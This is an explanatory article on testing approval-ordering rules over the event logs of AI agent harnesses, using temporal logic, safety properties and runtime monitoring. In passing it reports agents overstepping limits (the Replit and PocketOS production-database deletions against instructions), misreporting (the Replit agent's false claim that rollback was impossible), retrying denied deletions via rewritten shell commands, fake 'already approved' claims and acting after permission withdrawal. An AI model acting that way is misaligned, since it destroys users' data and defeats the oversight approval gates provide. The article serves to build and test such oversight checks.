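# Testing ordering rules over the event log of an AI agent's run

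## Agent runs, event logs and approval gates

An AI agent combines a language model with a program called the *harness*. The model only writes text, and the harness carries out the actions that text specifies, such as opening files, running commands or changing database records. The harness also sends requests to the model, prompts people for permission and records events in sequence. A developer can later check this record for events in the wrong order, such as a deletion that began before anyone had allowed it. An *ordering rule* states which events must come before which others.

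### From a reply to an action

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, catalogues thirty decisions that go into building a harness. Joshi treats the model as untrusted throughout and describes its reply as "a request, not a decision". The model makes this request through a *tool call*, which is structured output containing a tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, the call id. Nothing happens until the harness runs the tool, and the harness can reject the call instead.

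Pocock's *Permission request* describes the remaining steps. The harness compares the call with its permission settings and any saved approvals. If the settings allow the call, the tool runs immediately. Otherwise, the harness pauses and shows the call to the user, who can approve it once, approve it for the rest of the session, or deny it. If the user approves the call, the harness runs the tool. If the user denies it, the harness sends the refusal back to the model as though it were the tool's output, and the model may try something else. The *approval gate* is the code that holds a call until someone approves it.

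Someone has to decide which calls the gate holds. The usual candidates are *destructive calls*, which delete or overwrite something that is hard to restore, but a harness cannot directly detect them. The harness in TrueFoundry's *Human in the Loop* relies on metadata that comes with each tool and can require approval for tools marked as destructive or as not read-only. Mastra's *Tool approvals and permissions* lets developers set "allow", "ask" or "deny" for a single tool or a whole category. Its sample code categorizes tools by name: names containing "write" or "delete" go under "edit", those containing "execute" go under "execute", and all others go under "read". A tool called `drop_table` would therefore count as a read, so a gate that applied these categories correctly could still let a deletion through.

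A *run* is one execution of the agent, from the message that starts the work to its recorded end. During the run, the harness appends entries to an *event log* and never rewrites earlier ones. Each tool call should leave three separate entries, recording when the model requested it, when the tool started and when the tool finished. The entries need to be separate because a request changes nothing outside the harness, but a tool that has started may already be deleting things. An *approval event* is a separate entry recording that an authorised person allowed a particular call.

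The call id links these entries. Tools can run in parallel and finish in a different order than they started, and Joshi points out that a harness that always closes the oldest open call will then attach a result to the wrong call. Joshi also requires the harness to log a side effect before performing it. A harness that logged it afterwards could delete a file, then crash before recording the deletion.

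### Two runs with the same ending

Suppose a person types "clear out old backups" to an agent with two tools, one that lists backups and one that deletes a backup by number. The table shows the log of a correct run next to that of a faulty run, in which events 7 and 8 are swapped.

| Event | Correct run | Faulty twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | user message: "clear out old backups" | user message: "clear out old backups" |
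| 2 | c1 `list_backups` requested | c1 `list_backups` requested |
| 3 | c1 started | c1 started |
| 4 | c1 finished | c1 finished |
| 5 | c2 `delete_backup(17)` requested | c2 `delete_backup(17)` requested |
| 6 | approval requested for c2 | approval requested for c2 |
| 7 | **approval granted for c2** | **c2 started** |
| 8 | **c2 started** | **approval granted for c2** |
| 9 | c2 finished | c2 finished |
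| 10 | run ended | run ended |

Call c1 only reads, so the harness starts it without asking for approval. The model picks backup 17 from the list c1 returns and requests its deletion as c2. Event 1 does not count as consent to this deletion, because the person had not yet seen which backups the model would treat as old. The approval applies to c2 and backup 17.

In the faulty run, the harness shows the question and then runs the deletion without waiting for the answer, so the deletion is already under way when the person clicks "approve". A single missing "wait" in asynchronous code would be enough to cause this.

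A test that inspects the disk passes both runs, because both end with backup 17 gone and every other backup in place. A test that checks whether the log contains an approval for c2 also passes both, because the two logs contain the same ten events. The person at the keyboard, if asked, would truthfully say that they had approved the deletion. The logs differ only in the positions of two entries, so a test has to check positions to find the fault.

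The difference matters when the person clicks "deny", for example because they notice that backup 17 is the last good copy. The correct harness then never starts c2, but the faulty one has already started the deletion.

A developer could also catch this bug without an ordering rule, by scripting a denial and checking that the backup survives. That is a good test to have, but it covers only the situations the developer thought to script, and the person's answer can't be changed in recordings of real use. Whenever the person said yes, the disk looks fine afterwards, but an ordering rule still finds the fault.

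### What real harnesses emit

The ten-event log is idealised, but it is fairly close to the logs of real agents. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, connects to editors and other client programs through a component called the App Server. In *Unlocking the Codex harness*, Chen (2026) describes how the server can request the client's approval before running an action, then pause until the client replies "allow" or "deny". Codex also stores the event history, so a client that loses its connection can reconnect and show the same timeline.

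The reference documentation, OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, gives the order of messages for a command that needs approval:

1. `item/started` shows the command as pending.
2. `item/commandExecution/requestApproval` asks for a decision.
3. The client responds with one, for example `accept` or `decline`.
4. `serverRequest/resolved` confirms that the request is no longer open.
5. `item/completed` carries the final status, which is completed, failed or declined.

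The first of these, `item/started`, corresponds to event 5 in the example, the request for the call, and not to "c2 started". It arrives before the approval request, so a test that treated it as the start of execution would report a violation for every properly approved command. No message in the sequence marks the moment when the command begins to run. The closest evidence is the command's output, which the server streams in separate messages. Output that arrives before the decision would prove that the command started early, but a lack of output would prove very little, since many deletions print nothing.

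OpenAI specifies that `serverRequest/resolved` confirms that the request "has been answered or cleared", so it can appear when nobody approved anything. The approval is in the client's response.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, splits the same sequence into different events. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can export a `tool_decision` event for each permission decision and a `tool_result` event for each tool that completes to an organisation's monitoring system. Both carry the same `tool_use_id`, which serves as the call id. The decision event records "accept" or "reject" along with the source of the decision. The source `user_temporary` can mean that a person chose "Yes" at a prompt, while `config` covers decisions that came from settings or rules without any prompt, so a test that treated every "accept" as a person's approval would be wrong.

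In both products the requests, decisions and results are easy to find, but the start of execution, which the example rule depends on most, takes some reconstruction. Claude Code can export traces, which are records of timed intervals, with separate intervals for each tool call's wait on a permission decision and its execution. But tracing is off by default. Without it, a tester could estimate when execution started by taking the time of the `tool_result` event and subtracting the duration that the event also reports.

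### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, an AI-assisted coding platform, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a customer who had been trying out the product. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

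Lemkin complained about the lack of permission as much as about the loss. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he claimed that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reports that, in screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". In a 20 July post reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". He announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. Fortune adds that Replit improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

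Both parties agree that the agent deleted production data. The evidence that it did so against instructions comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's replies when he questioned it. Those replies deserve little weight. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data, and its explanation that it had "panicked" is text that a model produced when asked for a reason. The press accounts draw on posts and screenshots, not an event log, so it is hard to tell whether the freeze was ever more than an instruction to the model. Two of Replit's remedies, the separate databases and the planning mode, put restrictions on the agent into software, which suggests that the freeze was only an instruction.

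In the example log's format, the Replit run would show a deletion requested, started and finished, with events 6 and 7 missing. It also differs from the faulty twin in that the damage was obvious at once, because Lemkin wanted to keep the data. If he had wanted those records deleted, the result would have looked correct, and only someone checking the log would have found that the deletion was unapproved.

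Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups in a single call to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds, with "No confirmation step", as quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). The agent had been given written rules against destructive actions. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that rules in prompts and configurations do not work as enforceable controls.

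### Checking afterwards and blocking beforehand

*Offline checking* tests a rule against the log after a run has ended. It can only report what went wrong, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database. *Online enforcement* tests the rule before each call and blocks any call that would break it. TrueFoundry documents a gate of this kind, in which the harness emits an event named `tool.approval_required` instead of executing the tool, and resumes only when the client sends back a decision. Both methods can use the same rule. The gate checks for an approval of c2 just before c2 starts, and a *checker*, the code that reads a log and reports violations, checks for one before each start in the log. (In Joshi, "checker" means the permission check that runs before a command.) This works because starting a call before its approval is a violation as soon as it happens, whatever follows. Theorists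 call such a rule a safety property.

Offline checking is still useful when a gate exists, because the gate is code and can be wrong. The faulty twin comes from a harness that has a gate and requests approval. Joshi scored his own harness against a thirty-item checklist and found that 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 were untested. Most of the items concern other things, such as retries and display, and Joshi did the scoring alone, so the figures can't be used as a failure rate for approval gates. But the failed items include the precedence of permission rules and the exact parsing of shell commands, and a gate depends on both.

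With a gate, as Pocock notes, the agent is blocked until somebody answers, which is a nuisance when nobody is watching. A checker doesn't delay the run, and developers can apply new rules to past runs. But it depends entirely on the log, so if the harness writes the approval entry late, a correct run will look exactly like one in which the agent acted before approval.

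## Ordering rules as safety properties

The correct run and its faulty twin contain the same ten events, so only a rule about the order of events can distinguish them. In logic, a *trace* is a sequence of events, here the entries of one event log in order. (Monitoring tools use the same word for records of timed intervals.) A *prefix* is a beginning of a trace, such as its first six events. The empty sequence and the whole trace also count as prefixes. A *property* is a set of traces, here the traces that a rule allows. The rule "no destructive call starts before a person has approved it" corresponds to the set of all possible logs that obey it. A harness satisfies the rule if every log it could produce is in that set, but a test checks only some of those logs.

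### Beginnings that no continuation can repair

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties of programs into two types. A *safety property* states that "something will not happen", and a *liveness property* states that "something must happen". Lamport was studying programs whose processes run at the same time, which have too many possible execution orders to test them all. A safety property need not involve harm, so a rule against greeting the user twice would also be one.

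These descriptions are informal, and it isn't always obvious which of them fits a given rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave definitions that settle the matter:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that is in P.

The prefix in the definition of safety is a *bad prefix*, meaning that no later events can make the run obey the rule. In the faulty twin, the first six events are not a bad prefix, because the correct run begins with the same six and obeys the rule. Event 7 completes a bad prefix because c2 starts there without an earlier approval, and any approval written later would come after that start. A checker can therefore report event 7 as the exact point of failure.

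The same argument applies to any log that breaks the rule. In such a log, a destructive call starts at some position i, and no earlier entry approves it. Both facts depend only on the first i entries, and later entries can't change them because the log is append-only. Those i entries therefore form a bad prefix. Since every log that breaks the rule has such a prefix, the rule is a safety property.

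Alpern and Schneider point out that safety properties can never require anything to happen. A harness that never runs a tool therefore satisfies the approval rule. They also note that the intersection of safety properties is itself a safety property, so a suite of twenty ordering rules behaves like a single rule, and a log that fails the suite fails at an identifiable event.

Many requirements are a mixture. "c2 does not start until someone approves it, and someone does approve it" has a first half that a log can refute partway through and a second half that it can't. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits in this way, into a safety property and a liveness property that together are equivalent to it. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can do without it:

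1. Take any property P. Let Q be the set of traces with no bad prefix for P. Q is a safety property, and it contains P.
2. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or have a bad prefix for P. A trace in both Q and L has no bad prefix, so it must be in P.
3. L is a liveness property. Any finite beginning is either already bad, in which case all its continuations are in L, or it has a continuation in P, which is also in L.

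So a tester can split any vague requirement about single runs into a part that an unfinished log could show was violated and a part that no unfinished log could.

### Writing the rule with four operators

Temporal logic adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 (Lamport, 2024, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*). Four operators are enough to express the approval rule and similar rules. Each gives a formula that is true or false at a particular position in a trace.

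| Formula | True at position i when |
|---|---|
| always p | p is true at i and at every later position |
| eventually p | p is true at i or at some later position |
| once p | p is true at i or at some earlier position |
| p weak-until q | q is true at i or at some later position, and p is true at every position from i up to that one; or p is true at i and at every later position |

Let d mean "c2 starts here" and a mean "a person's approval of c2 is recorded here". In the correct run a is true only at event 7 and d only at event 8. In the faulty twin it is the other way round. The rule for c2 then has two natural forms:

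1. always (d → once a)
2. (not d) weak-until a

Form 1 means that wherever c2 starts, an approval of c2 is already in the log. The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is true wherever its first part, d, is false, so entries where c2 does not start pass automatically. Form 2 means that c2 does not start until someone approves it, or that it never starts at all. The rule for a whole run joins one such formula for each destructive call. This assumes that every approval names the call it approves.

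The two forms allow exactly the same traces. Suppose form 1 is true of a trace. If the trace contains no approval, "once a" is false everywhere, so d must be false everywhere, and the "never starts" half of form 2 is true. If the trace contains an approval, the earliest one is at some position k. Before k, "once a" is false, so d is false there too. So no start occurs before k and an approval occurs at k, as form 2 requires.

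Now suppose form 2 is true. If c2 never starts, form 1 is true because d is never true. Otherwise, there is an approval at some position k before which c2 does not start. So c2 can start only at position k or later, where "once a" is true, and form 1 is therefore true.

Form 1 is easier to check by reading a log in order, because at each entry it refers only to entries that the checker has already read. In the faulty twin, the part in brackets is false at event 7 and true at the other nine events, including all those after the approval. A checker that evaluated the bracketed part only at the end of the log would miss the violation.

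Form 2 is easier to get wrong. A checker should evaluate it once, at event 1. Putting another "always" in front would make the correct run fail, because the rule would be checked again at event 8, when c2 starts, and weak-until doesn't count earlier events such as the approval at event 7. Using the ordinary "until" is also a mistake, because it requires the approval to arrive eventually. It would report a violation when the person clicks "deny" and the harness correctly leaves the backup alone.

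### The precedence pattern

Mistakes like these are common enough that researchers have collected ready-made formulas. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) catalogues the rules that people most often write for tools that verify models of software and hardware. The approval rule is an instance of the paper's *precedence* pattern, in which one event can occur only if another has occurred first. The paper's example is a lock that a system grants only in response to a request.

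Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a page from the same project, gives the formula as `!P W S`. This is form 2, with P for the deletion, S for the approval and W for weak-until. The 1999 paper requires S to come strictly before P, while the web formula also allows both to be true at the same moment. This difference doesn't matter if each log entry records only one event, but it would matter for a harness that wrote a single "approved and started" entry, because that entry wouldn't show whether the harness had waited for approval before starting.

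DECLARE, a language that describes business processes with a list of constraints instead of a flowchart, also has a precedence constraint, with the same meaning. An analyst who checks whether a company approves payments before making them is using the same kind of rule.

The catalogue also contains the *response* pattern, `[](P -> <>S)`, where `[]` is "always" and `<>` is "eventually". With the same two events, it means that every deletion is eventually followed by an approval. This formula would be easy to write by mistake for "deletions need approvals". The faulty twin satisfies it because the approval comes one event after the start, while the correct run fails it because its approval comes before the start and no other approval follows.

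To see which patterns people use, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields such as avionics, databases and communication protocols. Of these, 511 matched a pattern in the catalogue, but only 26 were precedence rules, against 245 response rules. The sample is old and includes student projects, so we can't use it to predict what testers of agents will need. About ten of the specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula either didn't match its prose description or made no sense. Most of these formulas came from people who built or studied verification tools, which is a good reason to copy a known formula and then try it on a log that should fail.

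Each pattern can also apply to only part of a run. The freeze that Lemkin had asked for would be an "absence" rule with the scope "after Q until R". Once the freeze begins, no write to production may start until someone lifts it. Specification Patterns gives the template as `[](Q & !R -> (!P W R))`. This too is a safety property, since the log becomes a bad prefix as soon as a write starts during the freeze. But the rule needs log entries that record when the freeze began and ended. If the freeze was declared only in chat, someone has to decide which message started it before a checker can test the rule.

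### When an ordering rule becomes an invariant

Strictly, an invariant is a condition on a single state of a program that is true in every state the program reaches, though programmers often use the word for any rule that must never be broken. Lamport's example is a buffer that can hold at most b messages. The number of messages in it must always be between 0 and b, and a snapshot of the program at any moment is enough to check that.

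A snapshot that shows only that c2 is running could come from either run, so it is not enough to check the approval rule. Lamport had the same difficulty with his "bakery" algorithm, in which processes take numbers, like customers at a counter, before they enter a section of code that only one may use at a time. He wanted to prove that processes enter in order of arrival, but he could not state this directly as an invariant because it is a property of sequences of events. One solution, he wrote, was to add "fictitious variables", including a clock that advances each time a process reads it. The recorded times then make the necessary history part of the current state.

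The retrospective generalises this. Adding variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, which Lamport says became obvious once safety had a rigorous definition. Variables that record the past are now called history variables.

The approval rule needs two of them. Let A be the set of calls that people have approved so far, and D the set of destructive calls that have started. Both start empty. An approval event adds its call to A, and the start of a destructive call adds that call to D. The rule then becomes "D is a subset of A", which a checker can test on each state separately.

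| State after event | Correct run: D | Correct run: A | Faulty twin: D | Faulty twin: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| 7 | empty | c2 | **c2** | **empty** |
| 8 | c2 | c2 | c2 | c2 |

The faulty twin breaks the invariant only in the state after event 7. The two runs are in identical states from event 8 onwards, so a checker that compares D with A only at the end of the log passes both. This is the earlier example's test, which looks for an approval of c2 anywhere in the log.

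The harness also needs A. Lamport stresses that what a program does next depends only on its current state. A gate can therefore obey the rule only if it keeps the approvals somewhere, in memory or on disk. If a restart wipes them, the gate has to read them back from the log or ask the person again. A checker has no access to the harness's memory and builds its own copy of A from the log, so its result can differ from the gate's if an approval reached only one of the two.

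### Rules with "eventually", on open and finished logs

The rule "every approval request is eventually answered" is similar to the approval rule and concerns some of the same events, but it is a liveness property. It can be written as "always (r → eventually s)", where r is a request for approval and s is its answer, either yes or no. Alpern and Schneider call rules of this form *leads-to* properties and class them as liveness. A log that stops at event 6, with the question still on the screen, does not break the rule, because the person could still answer tomorrow.

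A harness that loses every answer would therefore never fail this rule while its runs stay open. To catch that fault, a tester can add a deadline, such as "every approval request gets an answer within an hour". This is a safety property, because a log that contains an unanswered request and an entry stamped two hours after it is a bad prefix. Someone has to choose the time limit, though, and a person who answers after 61 minutes will cause a failure even if the harness did nothing wrong.

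The end of the run also works as a deadline. Alpern and Schneider define properties over infinite sequences and make a terminating execution infinite by repeating its final state forever. That works for program states but is awkward for events. If the last entry is "c2 started", repeating it adds starts that never happened, which would break a rule that each call starts at most once. The usual alternative for logs is *finite-trace semantics*, in which "later positions" stop at the last entry. "Eventually s" then means that s occurs before the log ends, which can always be decided once the log is finished.

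The same formula can therefore give different results on the same entries, depending on whether more entries may follow.

| Entries so far | Approval comes before c2 starts | Every approval request gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Events 1–6, run still open | not broken so far | undecided |
| Events 1–6, run finished | true | false |
| Events 1–7 of the correct run, still open | true, whatever follows | true so far |
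| Events 1–7 of the faulty twin, still open | false, whatever follows | undecided |

The approval in the third row settles the ordering rule for c2, because any later start of c2 would come after it. The rule can't be settled for all destructive calls until the run ends, because the model might request another deletion. A checker that reads logs from live runs therefore needs at least three verdicts, "broken", "settled" and "not broken so far", and showing "not broken so far" as a pass would be misleading.

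Finite-trace semantics doesn't fix a formula that has the order backwards. The formula "every deletion is eventually followed by an approval" is still true on the finished faulty log.

### Rules that compare runs

Some requirements cannot be expressed as sets of traces. Suppose an agent can read a private file and post messages in public, and its developers want the file's contents to have no effect on the messages. Security researchers call this *non-interference*. A log might show the agent reading the file and then posting "The meeting is at three", but that log doesn't show whether the message would have been different if the file's contents had been different.

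To test whether an agent's message leaks information from a file, a tester runs the agent again with a different file and everything else unchanged. If the message changes, the two logs together are evidence of a leak, although neither shows a problem by itself. Whether a log is acceptable depends on which other logs the harness could have produced, so no list of allowed logs can express the rule. Theorists call such requirements *hyperproperties*.

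Language models make the comparison harder, because the message may vary even when the file stays the same. The tester would need to run the agent many times with each file and compare the two groups of messages statistically. A checker that reads one log at a time can't do this. It could instead test a cruder ordering rule, such as "no public message after the agent has read the private file". That rule stops the file from influencing later public messages, but it also forbids harmless ones.

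### An empty log, a crash and a late approval

An empty log satisfies the approval rule vacuously, because "always" covers every position and an empty log has none. This pass isn't evidence of whether the gate works. The definition of safety leads to the same result, because every log begins with the empty prefix, and if that prefix were bad, no run could obey the rule. An empty log may mean that the harness failed to write anything, but detecting that takes a different rule, such as one requiring that the log eventually contain "run ended". An empty log fails that rule under finite-trace semantics, because "eventually" needs at least one position.

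If the harness crashes after event 6, c2 has not started, so the approval rule has not been broken. Whether the unanswered request is a fault depends on whether the run can resume. If it can, the log is still open and an answer may come, but otherwise the log is finished and the request will never be answered. This cannot be determined from the formula, so the developers have to decide whether a crash ends the run and record that in the log, perhaps as a "run aborted" entry.

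If the faulty harness crashes after event 7, the first seven entries already contain the violation, so the checker doesn't need the missing three. If the correct harness crashes after event 8, the log satisfies the ordering rule, but the backup may be half deleted. A rule requiring every started call to finish would flag that log once the run counts as over. This assumes that the harness wrote its entries before it crashed.

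The approval rule exists to give a person the chance to prevent a deletion, so an approval that arrives after the deletion has started violates it, even though the person agreed. Some organisations also permit emergency actions that a manager signs off later. They can have a separate rule for that, "every emergency deletion is eventually approved", but it is a response rule and gives the manager no chance to prevent the deletion.

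## Which approval permits which action

The formula "always (d → once a)" permits too much, because "once a" becomes true when an approval enters the log and stays true until the run ends. If a means "a person has approved a deletion", then one approval permits every later deletion. Letting a mean "a person has approved c2" helps, but c2 could still start twice, start three days after the approval or delete a different backup. Each variant of the example log below contains a fault that this kind of rule misses, and each adds a clause to the rule.

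### The same call and the same arguments

Suppose the person approves call c2, which deletes backup 12, then denies call c3, which would delete backup 17. The model rewrites the denied request as a shell command, `rm backups/17.tar`, and the harness runs it as call c4 without asking. This log satisfies a rule that accepts any earlier approval, because c2 was approved. The fix is to count an approval only for the call it names, so that c4 needs its own. This still depends on the checker treating `rm` as destructive.

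The rule needs no clause for the denial, since a call that nobody has allowed may not start anyway. If the person denies c3 and then approves c4, the log passes, which seems right because people can change their minds. Khan (2026) is stricter in *Stop Means Stop*, which spells out the contract that the names and documentation of approval and stop features imply. One clause is that a rejected effect never executes. To apply that clause here, a checker would have to recognise that c3 and c4 delete the same file, which is hard for shell commands in general. Joshi lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action by writing it differently. According to Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions*, the agent library freeact avoids the problem by ending the agent's turn after a rejection, so the model can't immediately try again.

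In the next variant, the call ids match but the arguments don't:

- Event 7: approval granted for c2, `delete_backup(17)`
- Event 8: c2 started, `delete_backup(71)`

An approved call's arguments can change before it runs if the harness saves the call while it waits for an answer and something changes the saved copy. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited the approval features of ten agent runtimes and could measure this in eight of them. Three kept the approved arguments, one kept them unless somebody could write to its session store, and four let the arguments change after approval. Two of those four, LangGraph and Agno, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes.

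The approval and the start must therefore carry the same arguments, written h from here on. In practice, h can be a hash, a short code computed from the arguments that changes if any of them changes. A harness can also prevent a mismatch by design. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), which calls this fault "parameter drift", describes a harness that saves a snapshot of the complete call and runs that snapshot after approval.

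For a checker to compare arguments, the log has to record them twice, once as the person saw them and once as the tool received them. It would be natural for many harnesses to record them only in the request and use the call id everywhere else, but then the log wouldn't show the swap from 17 to 71. A person who sees `delete_backup(n)` in a dialog also can't tell which backup will be deleted, so freeact fills in the variables in shell commands before it asks for approval.

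Shipped products have had these faults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about faults, all since fixed, in which an agent product did something that an approval did not cover. In 12 of them, nothing changed between the approval and the action. For example, the product ran an approved command in a different directory, or with arguments that the dialog had left out. In the other five, something did change, as when a person approved `sh ./script.sh` and somebody rewrote the script before it ran. Santos-Grueiro selected all 17 for this type of fault, and 13 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail.

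The rule doesn't catch the rewritten script, because the arguments are identical and a comparison of h passes. The backup example would have the same problem if the tool renumbered the remaining backups after each deletion, since "17" could then mean a different file by the time c2 starts. One solution is to include in h whatever the person relied on, such as a hash of the script or the date of the backup. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recommends this approach. In the slides, an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, and the program checks the state again just before it acts and asks again if anything has changed.

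### Used, withdrawn or out of date

Now suppose c2 starts twice, both times with the right arguments. This could happen if the harness crashes just after the first start, restores its saved state and runs the approved call again. Deleting backup 17 twice may do no harm, but if the tool deletes "the oldest backup", the second start destroys a backup that nobody discussed. Kodathala and colleagues found five runtimes that executed an approved call twice when the run was rolled back to an earlier state and resumed.

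An approval should therefore permit one start. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that enforces this by using up the approval before the tool runs. If the harness crashes between those two steps, the person has to approve again, which is the safer way to fail.

The rule also needs to require that no withdrawal came between the approval and the start of the call. Otherwise, it would miss a case where the person approves c2 and then presses Stop, but c2 is already in a queue and starts anyway. The log would still contain an unused approval for the right call and arguments. A Stop applies to the whole run, so the checker should count it as a withdrawal for every call that has not started.

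Tests of the final result can miss this fault too. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Without a check at that moment, four of the five models tested made the change in all three tasks. They got full marks every time because the benchmark compares only the databases.

Withdrawing approval can't undo a call that has already started. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking permission blocks a retry but leaves the outcome of the original request unresolved. If c2 started one event before the Stop, the log passes the ordering rule, whatever happened to the backup. Khan's contract is stricter and forbids any effect after the caller has seen the run stop. To check that, a tester needs a log entry showing when the deletion took effect, which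 a start entry doesn't show.

Approvals can also become outdated. A person might approve c2 on Friday and close the laptop, and the run might resume on Monday and delete the backup. If the newer backups had turned out to be corrupt by then, the person would have said no. UT Austin's sample code makes each approval expire after 15 minutes. With a limit like this, the verdict depends partly on time, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports timed rules whose verdict on the same action changes only because time has passed.

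### Claims of consent

In the last variant, nobody approved anything. The model requests `delete_backup(17)` with the description "user already approved this", or another agent sends the message "Approved, go ahead". A checker that searched for the word "approved" would find it earlier in the log than the start of the deletion.

Only an approval event should count as approval, never text from the model, a tool or another agent, whatever its wording. Joshi includes claims of prior approval among his corner cases. One of his invariants, tagged "Tested", is that text from other agents and outside content never counts as consent.

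The approval event should also identify who gave the approval, because on a shared workspace approval from just any user may not be enough. UT Austin's sample approval stores the authenticated user, so a checker can compare the name with a list of people who may delete backups.

### The refined rule

With these clauses the rule becomes: a destructive call may start only if an authorised person has allowed that call with those arguments, and since then nobody has withdrawn the permission and the call has not already started. As a formula, for every destructive call c with arguments h:

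`always ( start(c,h) → previously ( (not withdraw(c) and not start(c,h)) since allow(c,h) ) )`

"Previously" means "at the event just before this one". The new operator, "since", is a backward-looking counterpart of "until". "p since q" is true at the current event if q is true at that event or was true at an earlier one, and p has been true at every later event up to and including the current one. In this formula, the "since" expression is true while there is an approval that nobody has used or withdrawn.

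The table tests the formula on two of the variants. The "live" columns give the value of the "since" part after each event. When the event is a start, the checker has to read the value in the row above.

| Event | Two deletions | Live? | Stop before the start | Live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | approval requested for c2 | no | approval requested for c2 | no |
| 7 | allow(c2,17) | yes | allow(c2,17) | yes |
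| 8 | start(c2,17) | no | withdraw(c2) | no |
| 9 | c2 finished | no | **start(c2,17)** | no |
| 10 | **start(c2,17)** | no | c2 finished | no |

In the run with two deletions, the start at event 8 is allowed because the value after event 7 is "yes". That start uses up the approval, so the start at event 10 violates the rule. In the other run, the withdrawal ends the approval at event 8, so the start at event 9 violates the rule. The table also shows why the formula needs "previously". Each start makes the "since" part false at its own event, so without "previously" every properly approved call would violate the rule.

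The checker needs to keep only one yes-or-no value for each pair of call and arguments. An approval sets it to "yes", a start or a withdrawal sets it to "no", and other events leave it unchanged. The earlier set A of approved calls can now shrink as well as grow. The rule is still a safety property, for the same reason as before.

All the clauses must refer to the same approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, somebody approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody approves the change again but later revokes that second approval. If a checker tests separately whether an approval is in force and whether there is an approval for the current version, both tests pass, even though no approval in force covers version 8. The "since" formula avoids this error by tying every condition to one allow event, provided that h includes the version.

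The time limit restricts how old the approval may be when the action starts, but the formula's "previously" can suggest measuring that age at the previous event instead. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes, the approval arrives at 14:00, and the next entry is the start of the action at 16:00. The previous event is the approval itself, so the checker measures its age as zero and accepts the start, although the approval expired at 14:15.

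The checker has to measure an approval's age up to the start event. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), a case study on Android, gives a step-by-step method for a "since" with a time limit. Under this method, the checker stores the age m of the newest live approval at the previous event and adds the gap g between that event and the current one. The start is in time if m + g is no more than the limit. In the example, m is 0 and g is 120 minutes, so the start fails the check. The checker therefore has to store a time for each live approval instead of just "yes".

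### Standing grants

When a person clicks "always allow", they approve calls that the model hasn't made yet. The refined rule would fail all of those calls, because no approval names them. Dropping the rule for them would be too lenient. A better solution is for the harness to write an allow entry for each call it lets through, with a reference to the grant that permits the call. Santos-Grueiro similarly counts an "Allow Always" only if the system derives a permission for each exact effect from a recorded scope that covers the operation's full input.

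The refined rule then stays as it is, and another rule covers the derived entries. Kodathala and colleagues' definition of scope is a good basis for that other rule. A call must match every argument the person approved, except those the grant explicitly leaves free within a stated bound. The grant works at most n times and only before it expires. For example, a grant might say "delete any backup numbered 1 to 20, at most five times, before 18:00". A checker can test each of these conditions, and should also check that nobody has revoked the grant.

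Some grants were made before the run started. In freeact, grants with "session" scope disappear when the session ends, but those with "always" scope are saved to a file. The log of a later run then has no event for the "always" grant, so a rule that uses "since" has no earlier event to refer to. The harness could copy the grants in force into the start of each log. Otherwise the checker has to read the file, which may have changed after the run.

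Joshi lists three things an approval can cover, which are the exact command, a command prefix with a visible description of what it covers, or a whole tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most production systems ask for approval of single commands or calls, but some, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool rather than the literal command.

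If a grant covers every call to `delete_backup`, the rule can't compare the approved arguments with those of the call, so a person who had backup 17 in mind has also permitted the deletion of backup 71. If the grant also has no count and no expiry, the rule can't enforce single use or a time limit either. It then checks little more than whether a person agreed to deletions at some point before the first one, which is almost the rule this section began with. A pass on such a log is correct but gives the tester very little information.

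Harnesses can make exceptions to an "allow" rule. In freeact, "ask" rules take precedence over "allow" rules, so a command that matches both still produces a prompt. Precedence needs its own test, because Joshi reports a corner case in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer denial. A checker should treat the newer denial as withdrawing the earlier approval.

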